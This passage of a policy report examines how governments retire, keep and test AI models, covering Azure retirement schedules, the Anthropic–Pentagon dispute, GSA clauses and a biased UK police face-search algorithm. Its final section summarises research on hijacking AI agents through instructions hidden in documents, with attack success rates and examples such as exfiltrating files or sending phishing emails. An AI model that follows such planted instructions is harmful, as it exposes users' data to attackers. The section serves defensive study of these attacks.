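| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Both | 15 May 2027 | 18 months |
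| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Azure commercial cloud | 23 April 2027 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Azure commercial cloud | 19 October 2026 | Almost 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Anthropic's own service | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |

Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. That is 61 days' notice, almost the same as Microsoft's minimum. The model's retirement date on Microsoft's cloud was six weeks earlier, so an agency has to check the hosting company's schedule as well as the developer's.

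Agencies that want to put off their next round of testing have a reason to choose the older model in Azure Government. Microsoft recommended replacing the last version of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 in its commercial cloud but with GPT-4.1 in Azure Government, where GPT-4.1 will be available five months longer than GPT-5.1.

Commercial lifetimes are also getting shorter. In Microsoft's June schedule, every generally available OpenAI model released from December 2025 onwards was due to retire about 12 months after release, compared with 18 months for most earlier models. GPT-5.6 took two months to reach Azure Government. If it also gets 12 months, and Microsoft follows its policy of matching government retirement dates to commercial ones, agencies will have it for about ten months. At that rate, a three-year contract would involve about three changes of model, up from one or two now.

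### Is a month long enough?

Revalidation can be quick if the agency has a test ready. Suppose the benefits agency has 300 old case files, and two caseworkers independently compare each new summary with the file. At 20 minutes per comparison, that takes 200 hours. Five caseworkers working on nothing else would finish in a week. If each could spend only one day a week on it, they would need five weeks, which is longer than Microsoft's overlap.

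That is one round of testing. If, for example, the new model leaves out dates of diagnosis, somebody has to rewrite its instructions and the caseworkers have to check the summaries again. A second full round would bring the total to ten weeks, not including the time needed to update the training and get the responsible official to approve the change. These numbers are invented, but they are modest for an agency that decides people's incomes. In the English chest scan programme, hospitals took two to six months from signing a contract to first clinical use, though they were installing the tools for the first time.

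The agency can gain time by testing the replacement in Microsoft's commercial cloud, where it becomes available about two months earlier. This works if the agency's rules allow real claimants' files there. Otherwise staff have to invent files. These are usually tidier than real ones, so tests on them tend to miss important faults, such as mishandling an illegible scan or two contradictory doctors' letters.

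Agencies can also avoid the rush by choosing a replacement that has been available for a while. An agency moving from the last version of GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 had at least six months to compare the two in Azure Government, but the model it moved to was already old. The 30 days are tight mainly for agencies that want the newest model.

### An order from the president

The Anthropic dispute was about how the military could use Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused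 on the 26th.

The next day Trump ordered most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon got six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, Associated Press, 2026). Hegseth also said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to foreign adversaries. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

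Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* describes the effect on the State Department, based on an internal document. The department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 in StateChat, its internal chatbot, and told staff who had built custom assistants on Claude to move them to another approved model by 6 March. That gave them a week, about a quarter of Microsoft's normal overlap.

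The replacement, GPT-4.1, had been out for more than ten months, compared with five for Sonnet 4.5. Its training data ended in May 2024, according to the document, while an anonymous source said that Sonnet 4.5's ran to June 2025. Without a search tool or an attached document, a diplomat's chatbot would no longer have had information about the fall of the Assad government in Syria or Trump's election to a second term. Users could correct this by supplying recent documents, but only if they knew that the model had changed.

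The department may have had little choice, because an agency in a hurry has to choose among models it has already approved, and in early 2026 those on government networks were often old. Agencies therefore have a strong reason to approve models from at least two vendors in advance and to keep a test suite that works with all of them.

The Pentagon's six-month deadline for removing Claude is the closest thing to an official estimate of how long it takes to replace a model built into other systems, although it was set during a political quarrel and not by engineers. It is about six times as long as the overlap in Azure Government, but may still have been too short. On 25 September, three weeks after the deadline, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the Pentagon could "continue to remove" Claude. That suggests the work was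 unfinished, though it may just be loose wording.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March over its designation as a supply chain risk, and has so far won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in Northern California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from carrying out national security work.

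On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by 14 October, so the September ruling still let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. Civilian agencies are buying Claude again through GSA's discounted deal.

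### What GSA's clause gives an agency

GSA was drafting its AI clause at the same time. It published a first draft in March 2026 and a revised one in June. The law firm PilieroMazza says the revised draft applied only where a language model processes government data. The final version took effect on 19 October.

| Subject | March draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the successor before the old model goes | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | The same |
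| Retirement controlled by another company | No exception | Contractor passes on the notice within five business days and makes best efforts to provide the successor |
| Changes that weaken safeguards or accuracy | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | The same |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for shutdown costs | Reasonable costs, if it broke the rules on political neutrality | At most 25% of the order, after termination for cause |

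The 30-day and 15-day periods stayed the same through both rounds of public comment. Most of the reactions collected in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) were about ideological bias and data protection, so there may have been little pressure to change the periods.

The clause gives the agency time to test a new model but no right to keep the old one, and the exception for third parties weakens it where agencies probably need it most. Suppose the benefits agency buys its assistant from a contractor that uses a model on Azure Government. Microsoft warns the contractor 60 days before retirement, and the contractor has five business days to tell the agency. That leaves the agency about 53 days, but for the first three weeks or so there may be no replacement in the government cloud to test. If so, the agency has the same 30 days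 it would have had without the clause.

The seven-day notice of harmful changes is useful, but Zava points out that it isn't advance warning. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, which could be months after it took effect. An agency that tests its own system regularly might well find the problem first.

The clause will spread gradually. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add it on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue agencies use to order the discounted chatbots. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that contracting officers can add it to existing contracts but don't have to. Where the clause applies, it overrides the vendor's terms of service. But it requires only reasonable efforts, so a vendor could probably retire a model on its usual date without breaching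 it.

None of this would have helped the State Department in February, because the clause binds contractors and the order came from the president. The final version also expanded the government's power to suspend use, which it can now do at any time and for any reason.

### A ban on switching models off

Trump went much further for national security systems. On 5 June 2026 he signed a memorandum that covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use such systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that military or intelligence staff depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

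It is unclear whether government approval would make all three acceptable or only the last. If only the last, a vendor could never have the power to switch a system off, even with permission. The word "capability" also sets a strict standard, because any company that runs a hosted model can stop running it, including the cloud companies that run the government's classified clouds. A contract can forbid this but can't remove the ability. Taken literally, the memo would require the government to hold the model itself.

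Agencies will presumably settle for contract terms. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memo's policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The terms will have to specify whether ordinary retirement counts as disabling a system. If it does, a vendor that retires every model on schedule would be repeatedly acting against the memo's policies, and the memo tells agencies to end contracts with such companies as far as the law allows. Agencies are unlikely to cancel Microsoft's contracts over this, but a vendor's lawyers would want a written term saying that ordinary retirement doesn't count.

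Agencies can waive the termination rule for up to a year at a time where national security requires it, but must report each waiver to the White House within 30 days. The rule applies to relationships with companies. The memo sets no limit on how long an agency may keep a model, although it requires rigorous testing of the systems it covers.

### Newer models or stable systems

NSPM-11 also requires the same agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to update their buying rules within 120 days to close the gap with what the public can use. This is consistent with the Pentagon's 30-day criterion for new models but in tension with the ban. Microsoft extends a new model to some deployment types only as older models retire and free up capacity. If vendors must keep every old model that some system depends on, the newest ones will take longer to arrive unless the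 government pays for more hardware.

A ban on changes could also delay repairs. Suppose a vendor finds that text hidden in a document can make a model reveal its instructions, and wants to add a filter to block this attack. If the filter also changes some ordinary answers, it could count as a material modification and need approval. That delay is probably not worthwhile for an assistant that reads letters from the public, but it may be for a weapons system, where an untested change could be more dangerous than the fault.

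The argument for retirement is that it forces agencies off old models they would otherwise never replace. The results so far are mixed, since Microsoft's upgrade in March made agencies' models newer, while the president's order in February made the State Department's model older. Neither change showed that the replacement was better for the agencies' work. Vendors mostly retire models to save money and hardware, so retirement dates have little to do with when a model becomes unsafe for a particular job.

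Letting agencies postpone a retirement, for a limited time and at their own expense, would solve much of the problem. Microsoft's extra year for GPT-4.1 in Azure Government comes close to this, but agencies didn't have to meet any conditions to get it. A better rule would require a recent test of the old model on the agency's own files and a dated plan for moving to a new one before each extension. An agency that couldn't meet these requirements would lose the model on the normal date. This would be harsh on the agencies with the fewest staff, but they are also the least likely to notice when an old model starts making mistakes.

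## Where do outdated models stay in service?

A vendor's retirement date takes a model out of service only if the vendor hosts it. Any other model stays in use until someone with the authority to remove it does so, and the people who notice it is out of date often lack that authority. British police, for example, search custody photographs with a face-matching algorithm released in 2020. A national laboratory told the government in March 2024 that the algorithm appeared to be biased, but the replacement will not be available to police forces until 2027.

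### Who can switch a model off

How long a model lasts depends mostly on who holds it.

| Where the model runs | Who can end its use | Who is likely to notice its age |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's cloud | The vendor or the agency | The vendor, which sets the retirement date |
| Agency's own servers | The agency, or the contractor that runs them | The technical staff, if anyone still looks after it |
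| Isolated classified network | The government, and the cloud company if it runs the network | A small number of cleared staff |
| Inside a device or a contractor's product | The supplier, or the agency by giving up the product | The supplier |
| Tuned for one agency | Whoever holds the tuned weights | The team that did the tuning |

Hosted models have the shortest lives. Even with Microsoft's extra year, GPT-4.1 will leave Azure Government 30 months after its release.

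A locally held model has no such limit. Suppose a city office bought a server in early 2025 with R1 installed, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. By December 2026 the model would be almost two years old, and under Microsoft's usual policy a hosted model of that age would have been retired months earlier. The office's copy would still work, and DeepSeek could not recall it or fix it remotely. The technician who installed it might have left, and the staff might know it only by the name on the login page.

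An agency can have a good reason to keep a local copy of a model. If a claimant appeals a decision from two years ago, the benefits agency might want to rerun the same model on the same file to see what the caseworker saw. It can't do that with a hosted model that the vendor has retired.

Isolated networks can have recent models. GPT-5.2 reached Microsoft's classified clouds about five weeks after its release because a large company was there to install it. A disconnected server run by a single military unit is more likely to fall behind, since someone has to carry in every update and get it approved. Few people outside the unit would know if its model was out of date.

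An agency may not know which model is inside a device or a contractor's product. A hospital using an AI tool for chest scans sees the product's name and version number and depends on the manufacturer for updates, as hospitals did with MRI scanners that ran Windows XP.

Tuning a model for one agency makes it harder to replace. The extra training doesn't carry over to a successor, so the agency has to repeat it, which requires the original training examples. If the base model is hosted, the agency still depends on the host.

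These types overlap. The police algorithm came from a private supplier, but it runs in a national system that the government provides, so the supplier could release better versions without the police ever getting them.

### How the police search works

The Police National Database pools records from every police force in the United Kingdom. The government added face search in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, bought the algorithm from the company Cognitec.

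An officer submits a still image of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone. The algorithm compares it with about 19 million police custody photographs, scores each for similarity and returns a list of candidates. A trained operator checks the list by eye and passes any likely match to an investigator, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it.

The police can set a threshold, the lowest score that gets a photograph onto the list. A higher threshold keeps out more innocent people but also misses more of the people the police are looking for.

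The version in use, 5.5, came out in 2020, and Cognitec is now on version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that later versions are more accurate and much less biased. The company wants to sell upgrades, but tests by NIST, the US standards agency, also show improvement. Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% with a 2024 one.

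If the 2021 upgrade installed version 5.5 and the replacement arrives in 2027, the police will have adopted the model about a year after its release and kept it for about six years. The formula for average model age then gives about four years, twice the age of the hypothetical R1 server today.

### What the laboratory tested

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory, which specialises in measurement, used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. The photographs included custody-style portraits, selfies, and snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The laboratory added one portrait of each volunteer to a set of about 180,000 real custody photographs, which was divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

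It then ran two sets of searches. In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's portrait was in the database, so the algorithm should have found it. In the other 3,914, the portrait had been removed, so anyone the algorithm returned was the wrong person.

With no threshold, the algorithm did almost perfectly on the first set, putting the right portrait at the top of the list in 3,510 searches. But without one, it also returns candidates when the right person isn't there. The table shows the results at five thresholds. The last four columns give the share of searches that returned a candidate when they should have returned none.

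| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned: all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At the 0.80 setting, Black women had the highest false-match rate, 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. Campaigners and journalists often quote ratios of about 100 to one from these figures, but those ratios are unreliable because the figure for white people probably rests on a single false match. At 0.70, which produced many more errors, the rate for Black people was a little over four times that for white people. The gap is large at both settings, and the laboratory found it statistically significant at 0.80, the setting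 it chose for that analysis.

People under 42 also had more false matches than older people. Biometric Update reported the opposite, perhaps by confusing this test with the American one.

Raising the threshold makes the algorithm miss more of the people it should find, and this effect also differs by ethnic group. At 0.90 it returned no wrong people, but it found the right person in only 87% of searches for Black volunteers, compared with 91% for white and 98% for Asian volunteers. The stricter setting could therefore disadvantage Black victims of crime whose attackers are also Black.

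A false match harms someone whose photograph is in the database rather than the person caught on CCTV. Most of the wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the submitted image, so the mix of people the police search for also affects who is harmed. The laboratory therefore estimated the demographic mix of false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70, assuming searches followed the pattern of recent arrests. White men made up 69% of those arrests but 29% of the false top candidates, while Asian men made up 7% of the arrests and 27% of the false top candidates. The real gap is probably smaller, because the test database had far more Asian men than police records do.

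The test was easier than real police work. The volunteers' faces were sharp and fully visible, whereas faces in CCTV images are often blurred and partly hidden. The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives the algorithm many more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. The test can show that the algorithm treats groups differently, but not how often it makes errors in real investigations.

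### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to National Police Chiefs' Council documents described in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey). The council ordered a higher threshold for possible matches, and the share of searches that produced one fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had become much less useful, and the council reversed the decision a month later.

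At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. The public evidence doesn't settle the main question, which is whether the police lost good leads or bad ones. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about seven of every 100 correct matches and removed every false one. If real searches behaved the same way, nearly all the missing candidates would have been the wrong people. But the right person can get a low score if the image is blurred, so the police must have lost a larger share of genuine matches than the laboratory did. They could have found out by checking how the cases ended for a sample of the extra candidates, but nobody seems to have published such a check.

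The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office did say that, at the threshold in use, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between ethnic groups are large. Unless the Home Office measured success in some other way, the police are probably using a threshold in that range.

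Responsibility for this choice is split between the Home Office and the police. A government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page describes the Home Office as the system's provider and police forces as its users, who must satisfy themselves that they are meeting their legal duty on equality. In another written answer, *Police*, the policing minister said that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds and that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces (Jones, 2026). The Home Office, which could replace the algorithm, therefore left its settings to the police, who wanted more leads from it.

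### Why the replacement is taking so long

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The Home Office upgrades the search algorithm |
| 2022 | Its own tests find more false matches for women than for men |
| March 2024 | The laboratory gives the Home Office its draft findings |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias and raise the threshold |
| October 2024 | Ministers learn of the bias, and police chiefs reverse the change |
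| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the findings and says it has bought a new algorithm |
| November 2026 | The Home Office says forces can start using the new algorithm in 2027 |

Jones gave the 2024 and 2025 dates for the laboratory's work and for ministers in an earlier written answer. The replacement will be available no sooner than 33 months after the draft findings, and about five years after the Home Office's own tests found a difference between men and women.

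Buying the new algorithm took only part of that time. The Home Office had bought and tested it by December 2025 and expected police to trial it early in 2026. In March, Jones said the trial would come "in the coming months". The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), dated November, says forces can roll it out "from next year". At least a year will therefore pass between the purchase and the first general use, as tends to happen when an agency has to fit new software into an old system. The algorithm is also part of a £26 million national face-matching service, so police are waiting for the whole project, not only a better model.

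Installing a newer version from Cognitec while the national service was being built would have been quicker. It is unclear why the Home Office didn't do this. The older software may have been hard to upgrade, or officials may not have wanted to pay for a product they were about to drop.

Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in laboratory tests, within a certain range of thresholds, the replacement algorithm from Idemia found the right person every time and returned no wrong people for any group. But the old algorithm also returned no wrong people at its strictest setting, and the police chose not to stay with the higher threshold. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), a group of MPs and peers, asked the home secretary in its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* whether the police would be restricted to the settings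 without significant bias.

### Who knew, and what it changed

The police algorithm is a legacy model that the government tested carefully and then left in use, so it isn't quite an unsupported model.

Few people outside the Home Office and the police could have objected. Even the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about 20 months after the Home Office saw the draft findings. The regulator called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), because it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies throughout.

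The Home Office's main defence is that trained people check every match. The laboratory didn't test those checks. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported on them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article. Some investigators didn't know that a match is a lead, not evidence. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users submitted images that were blurred or showed several faces.

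Nobody has published a figure for how many people this affected. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights passed on allegations that facial recognition errors had led to wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities, one of them after the laboratory's report came out. An MP or peer asked Jones whether anyone had estimated the number of misidentifications, and Jones gave no number in reply. Police ran just over half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, or about 6,000 a month, and now run 25,000 a month.

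### Fourteen years on one licence

The British police upgraded their algorithm once. According to Biometric Update, the police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it and stopped using it only in 2025. They gave no official reason for dropping it, though some people suspected cost or bias. A hosted model could hardly have lasted that long, because the vendor would have had to keep running it for all 14 years.

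The New South Wales police replaced an outdated model with their own adaptation of open-source software. This frees them from a supplier's licence but makes them responsible for every future update. If the staff who adapted the software leave, the police could end up with another model that nobody improves.

Biometric Update suggests that vendors or regulators should limit how long customers may use facial recognition software. A fixed limit would have ended the New South Wales licence years earlier, but it could also have left British police without face search while the replacement was delayed, which would have seriously hampered murder and kidnapping investigations. It would make more sense for a contract to require a new independent test every two years, say, and to end the licence if the buyer didn't have one done.

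### No public count

There seems to be no public count of the legacy models governments use, and the available records are a poor basis for one. The age of the British police algorithm is public because the Home Office commissioned a test and published the version number. Other old models could be known only to the people who run them.

Counting the outdated models in service would require each model's name, version and release date, and the date its supplier stops supporting it. The US inventories list uses of AI instead, and a single entry may cover a chatbot that offers several models or changes models during the year. They also leave out military and national security uses, so they miss the isolated networks. The British government can't yet properly count even its ordinary legacy systems.

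Hosted models would be the easiest to count. Microsoft and Amazon must know which government accounts still use an old model, because they bill for it, so a government could ask them for the totals. For locally held models, it would have to ask every agency and contractor, and those that had forgotten about a model would give the least reliable answers. An auditor could start smaller by asking each large agency to name its oldest AI model still in use, much as GAO did with legacy systems. That would find some bad cases but wouldn't give the average age of the models in use.

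A survey would probably find that the oldest models still in government use are scoring and image-recognition tools rather than chatbots. Agencies have used large language models widely only since about 2023, while police have been matching faces by computer for more than a decade. The scoring and image-recognition tools also get less attention.

GAO kept the names of the worst American legacy systems secret to avoid helping attackers, and a public list of old models with known weaknesses could carry the same risk. Governments could keep the detailed list private and publish only the totals by age and agency.

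A useful register would record each model's settings and the date of its last test as well as its version, because the same version can have very different error rates at different settings. One version of the British police algorithm returned the wrong person in none of the laboratory's searches for Black volunteers at one threshold and in half of them at another.

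## What goes wrong when a model is no longer maintained or tested?

A model's weights do not wear out, so if the benefits agency left its assistant alone for three years, the assistant would summarise a given file about as well on the last day as on the first. Its risks would still grow, because attackers would learn more, the rules and the claimants would change, and staff would probably connect it to systems its testers had not considered. Researchers have measured most of these effects, but mainly in laboratories or on old records. There is much less evidence of harm inside governments.

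### Attackers keep learning

An assistant that reads documents can't reliably separate its instructions from the text it has to process, so anyone whose letter or email it reads can plant instructions there. Researchers call this agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tricks the model into giving answers that its developer trained it to refuse. The benefits agency should worry mostly about hijacking, since caseworkers have little reason to jailbreak the assistant but an applicant might hide instructions in a letter.

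The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, has shown how quickly a good security result can go out of date. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from around the start of 2025 on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. In a simulated office, the strongest attack already in circulation hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others. The best one worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and chat settings that had not been used to develop them.

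The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% mostly reflected what attackers knew at the time. A model that nobody updates will move from 11% towards 81% as better attacks spread. Few attackers will put as much effort into one agency's assistant as two government institutes did, so the 81% is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

Attackers don't need to study the old model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without leaving any sign in the model's reply to its user. They succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

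The organisers then reran a sample of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest to beat, worked in 44% to 81% of tries against each of the others. None of the attacks collected on Qwen3 VL, an easy target, worked on Opus. CAISI, which helped to analyse the data, reported the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The models differed in robustness more than in age, so this isn't a direct test of old against new. But if an agency's old model is also less robust, attacks written for the newest models will probably work on it too.

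Two comparisons between generations suggest that newer models are often harder to attack. In the same rerun, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The true gap is probably smaller, because participants had written some of those attacks for the older model and none for the newer one. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the older system, using an already public weakness, and more than seven hours to develop a new one for the newer system.

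That test covered requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, which companies guard against unusually well. UK AISI found much less progress in other areas. It also found that general capability explained under 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and concluded that most of the difference comes from how much effort developers put into defence.

A model's security can depend more on its developer than on its age. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were 12 times as likely as those running the American models to follow planted malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's more capable V3.1 was less secure than R1-0528. The original R1, the model on the city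 office's forgotten server, did no better. It was only eight months old at the time, so its weakness had little to do with age. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the cost of jailbreaking four leading models, all on the market in July 2026, varied more than a hundredfold.

An office that holds its own copy of a model can still put a filter in front of it or install a later version. But someone has to do this, and the health service's record before WannaCry suggests it may not get done.

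### The world moves on

A model learns from data collected up to a certain date, and its predictions can get worse as the world changes after that. Statisticians call this drift. Vela, Sharp and colleagues measured it in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), before language models were in wide use. They tested four ordinary kinds of prediction model on 32 datasets covering patient delays in four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports, 11 share prices and the weather in Basel.

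They simulated thousands of launches. Each time they trained a model on one year of data, let a random number of days *d* pass, and tested it on newer data. Their measure was

relative error = error at age *d* / error when new

so a value of 1 means that the model is as good as on its first day. Quality fell with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and records. Vela and colleagues had deliberately left out records with sudden jumps, so the decline happened in data that would not have alarmed anyone.

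The decline was often hard to predict. One neural network worked well for a year and then quickly got much worse, while a simpler model trained on the same records stayed accurate for years. In some models, the typical error stayed reasonable while the worst errors grew. An agency that finds nothing wrong with a model after six months therefore knows little about how it will perform in its second year. A model's age here is the time since it was trained on current data. For a language model, this is longer than the time since release, because training data always end some months before launch.

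In hospitals, drift can affect treatment. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model that predicts, four hours after a patient enters intensive care, whether they will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model learned from patients treated from 2008 to 2010 and was then applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 of the later patients, about 11 of whom would develop sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had for the earlier ones. The test used past records, so the errors harmed no one. A hospital that kept such a model for nine years might find the false alarms nearly as harmful as the missed case, because busy staff learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

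Language models drift too. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reports that when models were trained further on text from a single year and tested on text from other years, their performance fell roughly in a straight line as the gap in years grew. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) tested how well models predicted events whose outcomes became known only after the models were released. All the models got substantially worse, some by more than 39%, and the cheaper "mini" versions did worse than the full ones.

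These models are old by now, and an agency today can give its assistant a search tool or paste the current eligibility rules into every request. This covers only the changes officials remember to include, and a summary that misses one will read just as smoothly. The problem grows with every extension of a model's life. GPT-4.1's knowledge will be more than three years old when the model leaves Azure Government.

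### Old test results

A test result also gets out of date when testers find better methods. When CAISI tried attacks for five malicious tasks once each, as most tests do, the average success rate was 57%. When it tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. The higher figure is more realistic, since an applicant who can submit a letter once can usually submit it again. An agency whose security report predates the routine use of repeated attacks would have the lower figure on file.

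Security tests that use a fixed list of attacks become outdated especially quickly. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences whose developers had reported that no attack got through, but which attackers easily bypassed after adapting their methods. The competition's organisers therefore want to hold regular rounds with new scenarios and the latest models.

That is sensible for the companies that took part, since they can use the results to train their next model, but it leaves out agencies that use older models. The OpenAI models in the competition came from the GPT-5 family, so GPT-4.1 was not included, although the State Department had moved its chatbot to it shortly before the results came out. UK AISI's trends report similarly covers models that were at the frontier when they were released. An agency that keeps a model for three years will probably find good public test coverage for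 the first few months and very little after that. It can commission its own test, as the Home Office did for the police face search.

### New powers for an old model

Suppose the benefits agency tested its assistant when it could only read files and write summaries. A year later the IT team lets it search claimants' emails, and a year after that it can send them letters. The model's name and weights haven't changed since the test, so the comparison periods in GSA's clause, which apply when the version changes, don't prompt the agency to test again. But a hijacked assistant could now send a claimant's medical records to a stranger, when before it could only have produced a misleading summary.

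CAISI tried something similar in its hijacking tests. It gave the agent a command line to run programs on the user's computer, and added attacks that tried to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, send all the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, or write personalised phishing emails to the user's contacts. CAISI could often get the agent to do all three. The original test suite covered none of these risks, so a good score on it would not have shown whether an agent was vulnerable to them.

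Moving a model to a different kind of work can also make it easier to hijack. In the competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked 8.9% of the time when it used ordinary software tools and 16.2% when it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Tool use was the more vulnerable setting in most other comparisons across models, and on average, so an agency can't assume that a result from one setting holds in another.

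Better software around a model can also make it more capable. After UK AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around a leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. In coding tests in late 2024, the best add-ons raised the success rate of the best models by almost 40%. Historically, even the strongest new model with only basic tools did not match the previous generation's best system. A test at launch may therefore understate what the model can do two years later.

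An agent that keeps notes between sessions can get worse even if its weights and powers stay the same. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) presents AgingBench, a benchmark that follows agents over long simulated timelines and traces their errors to the way they store, shorten and revise what they remember. The decline was sharp for facts that the agent had worked out from earlier information, and it could be hard to notice when the replies were well written. In the benefits agency, the assistant might correctly work out in 2026 that a claimant lives alone and still rely on that after the claimant has reported getting married.

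### One mistake in many offices

When ten offices use the same model, they share its faults. Suppose a particular trick has a 10% chance of working on any given model. If the offices share a model, there is a 10% chance that the trick works at all ten and a 90% chance that it works at none. If each office uses a different model and the models fail independently, the chance that it works at all ten is one in ten billion. On average, the trick works at one office in both cases.

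Real models' vulnerabilities are far from independent. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Buying from several vendors still helps, but a weak second model adds little protection against attacks that work on a strong one.

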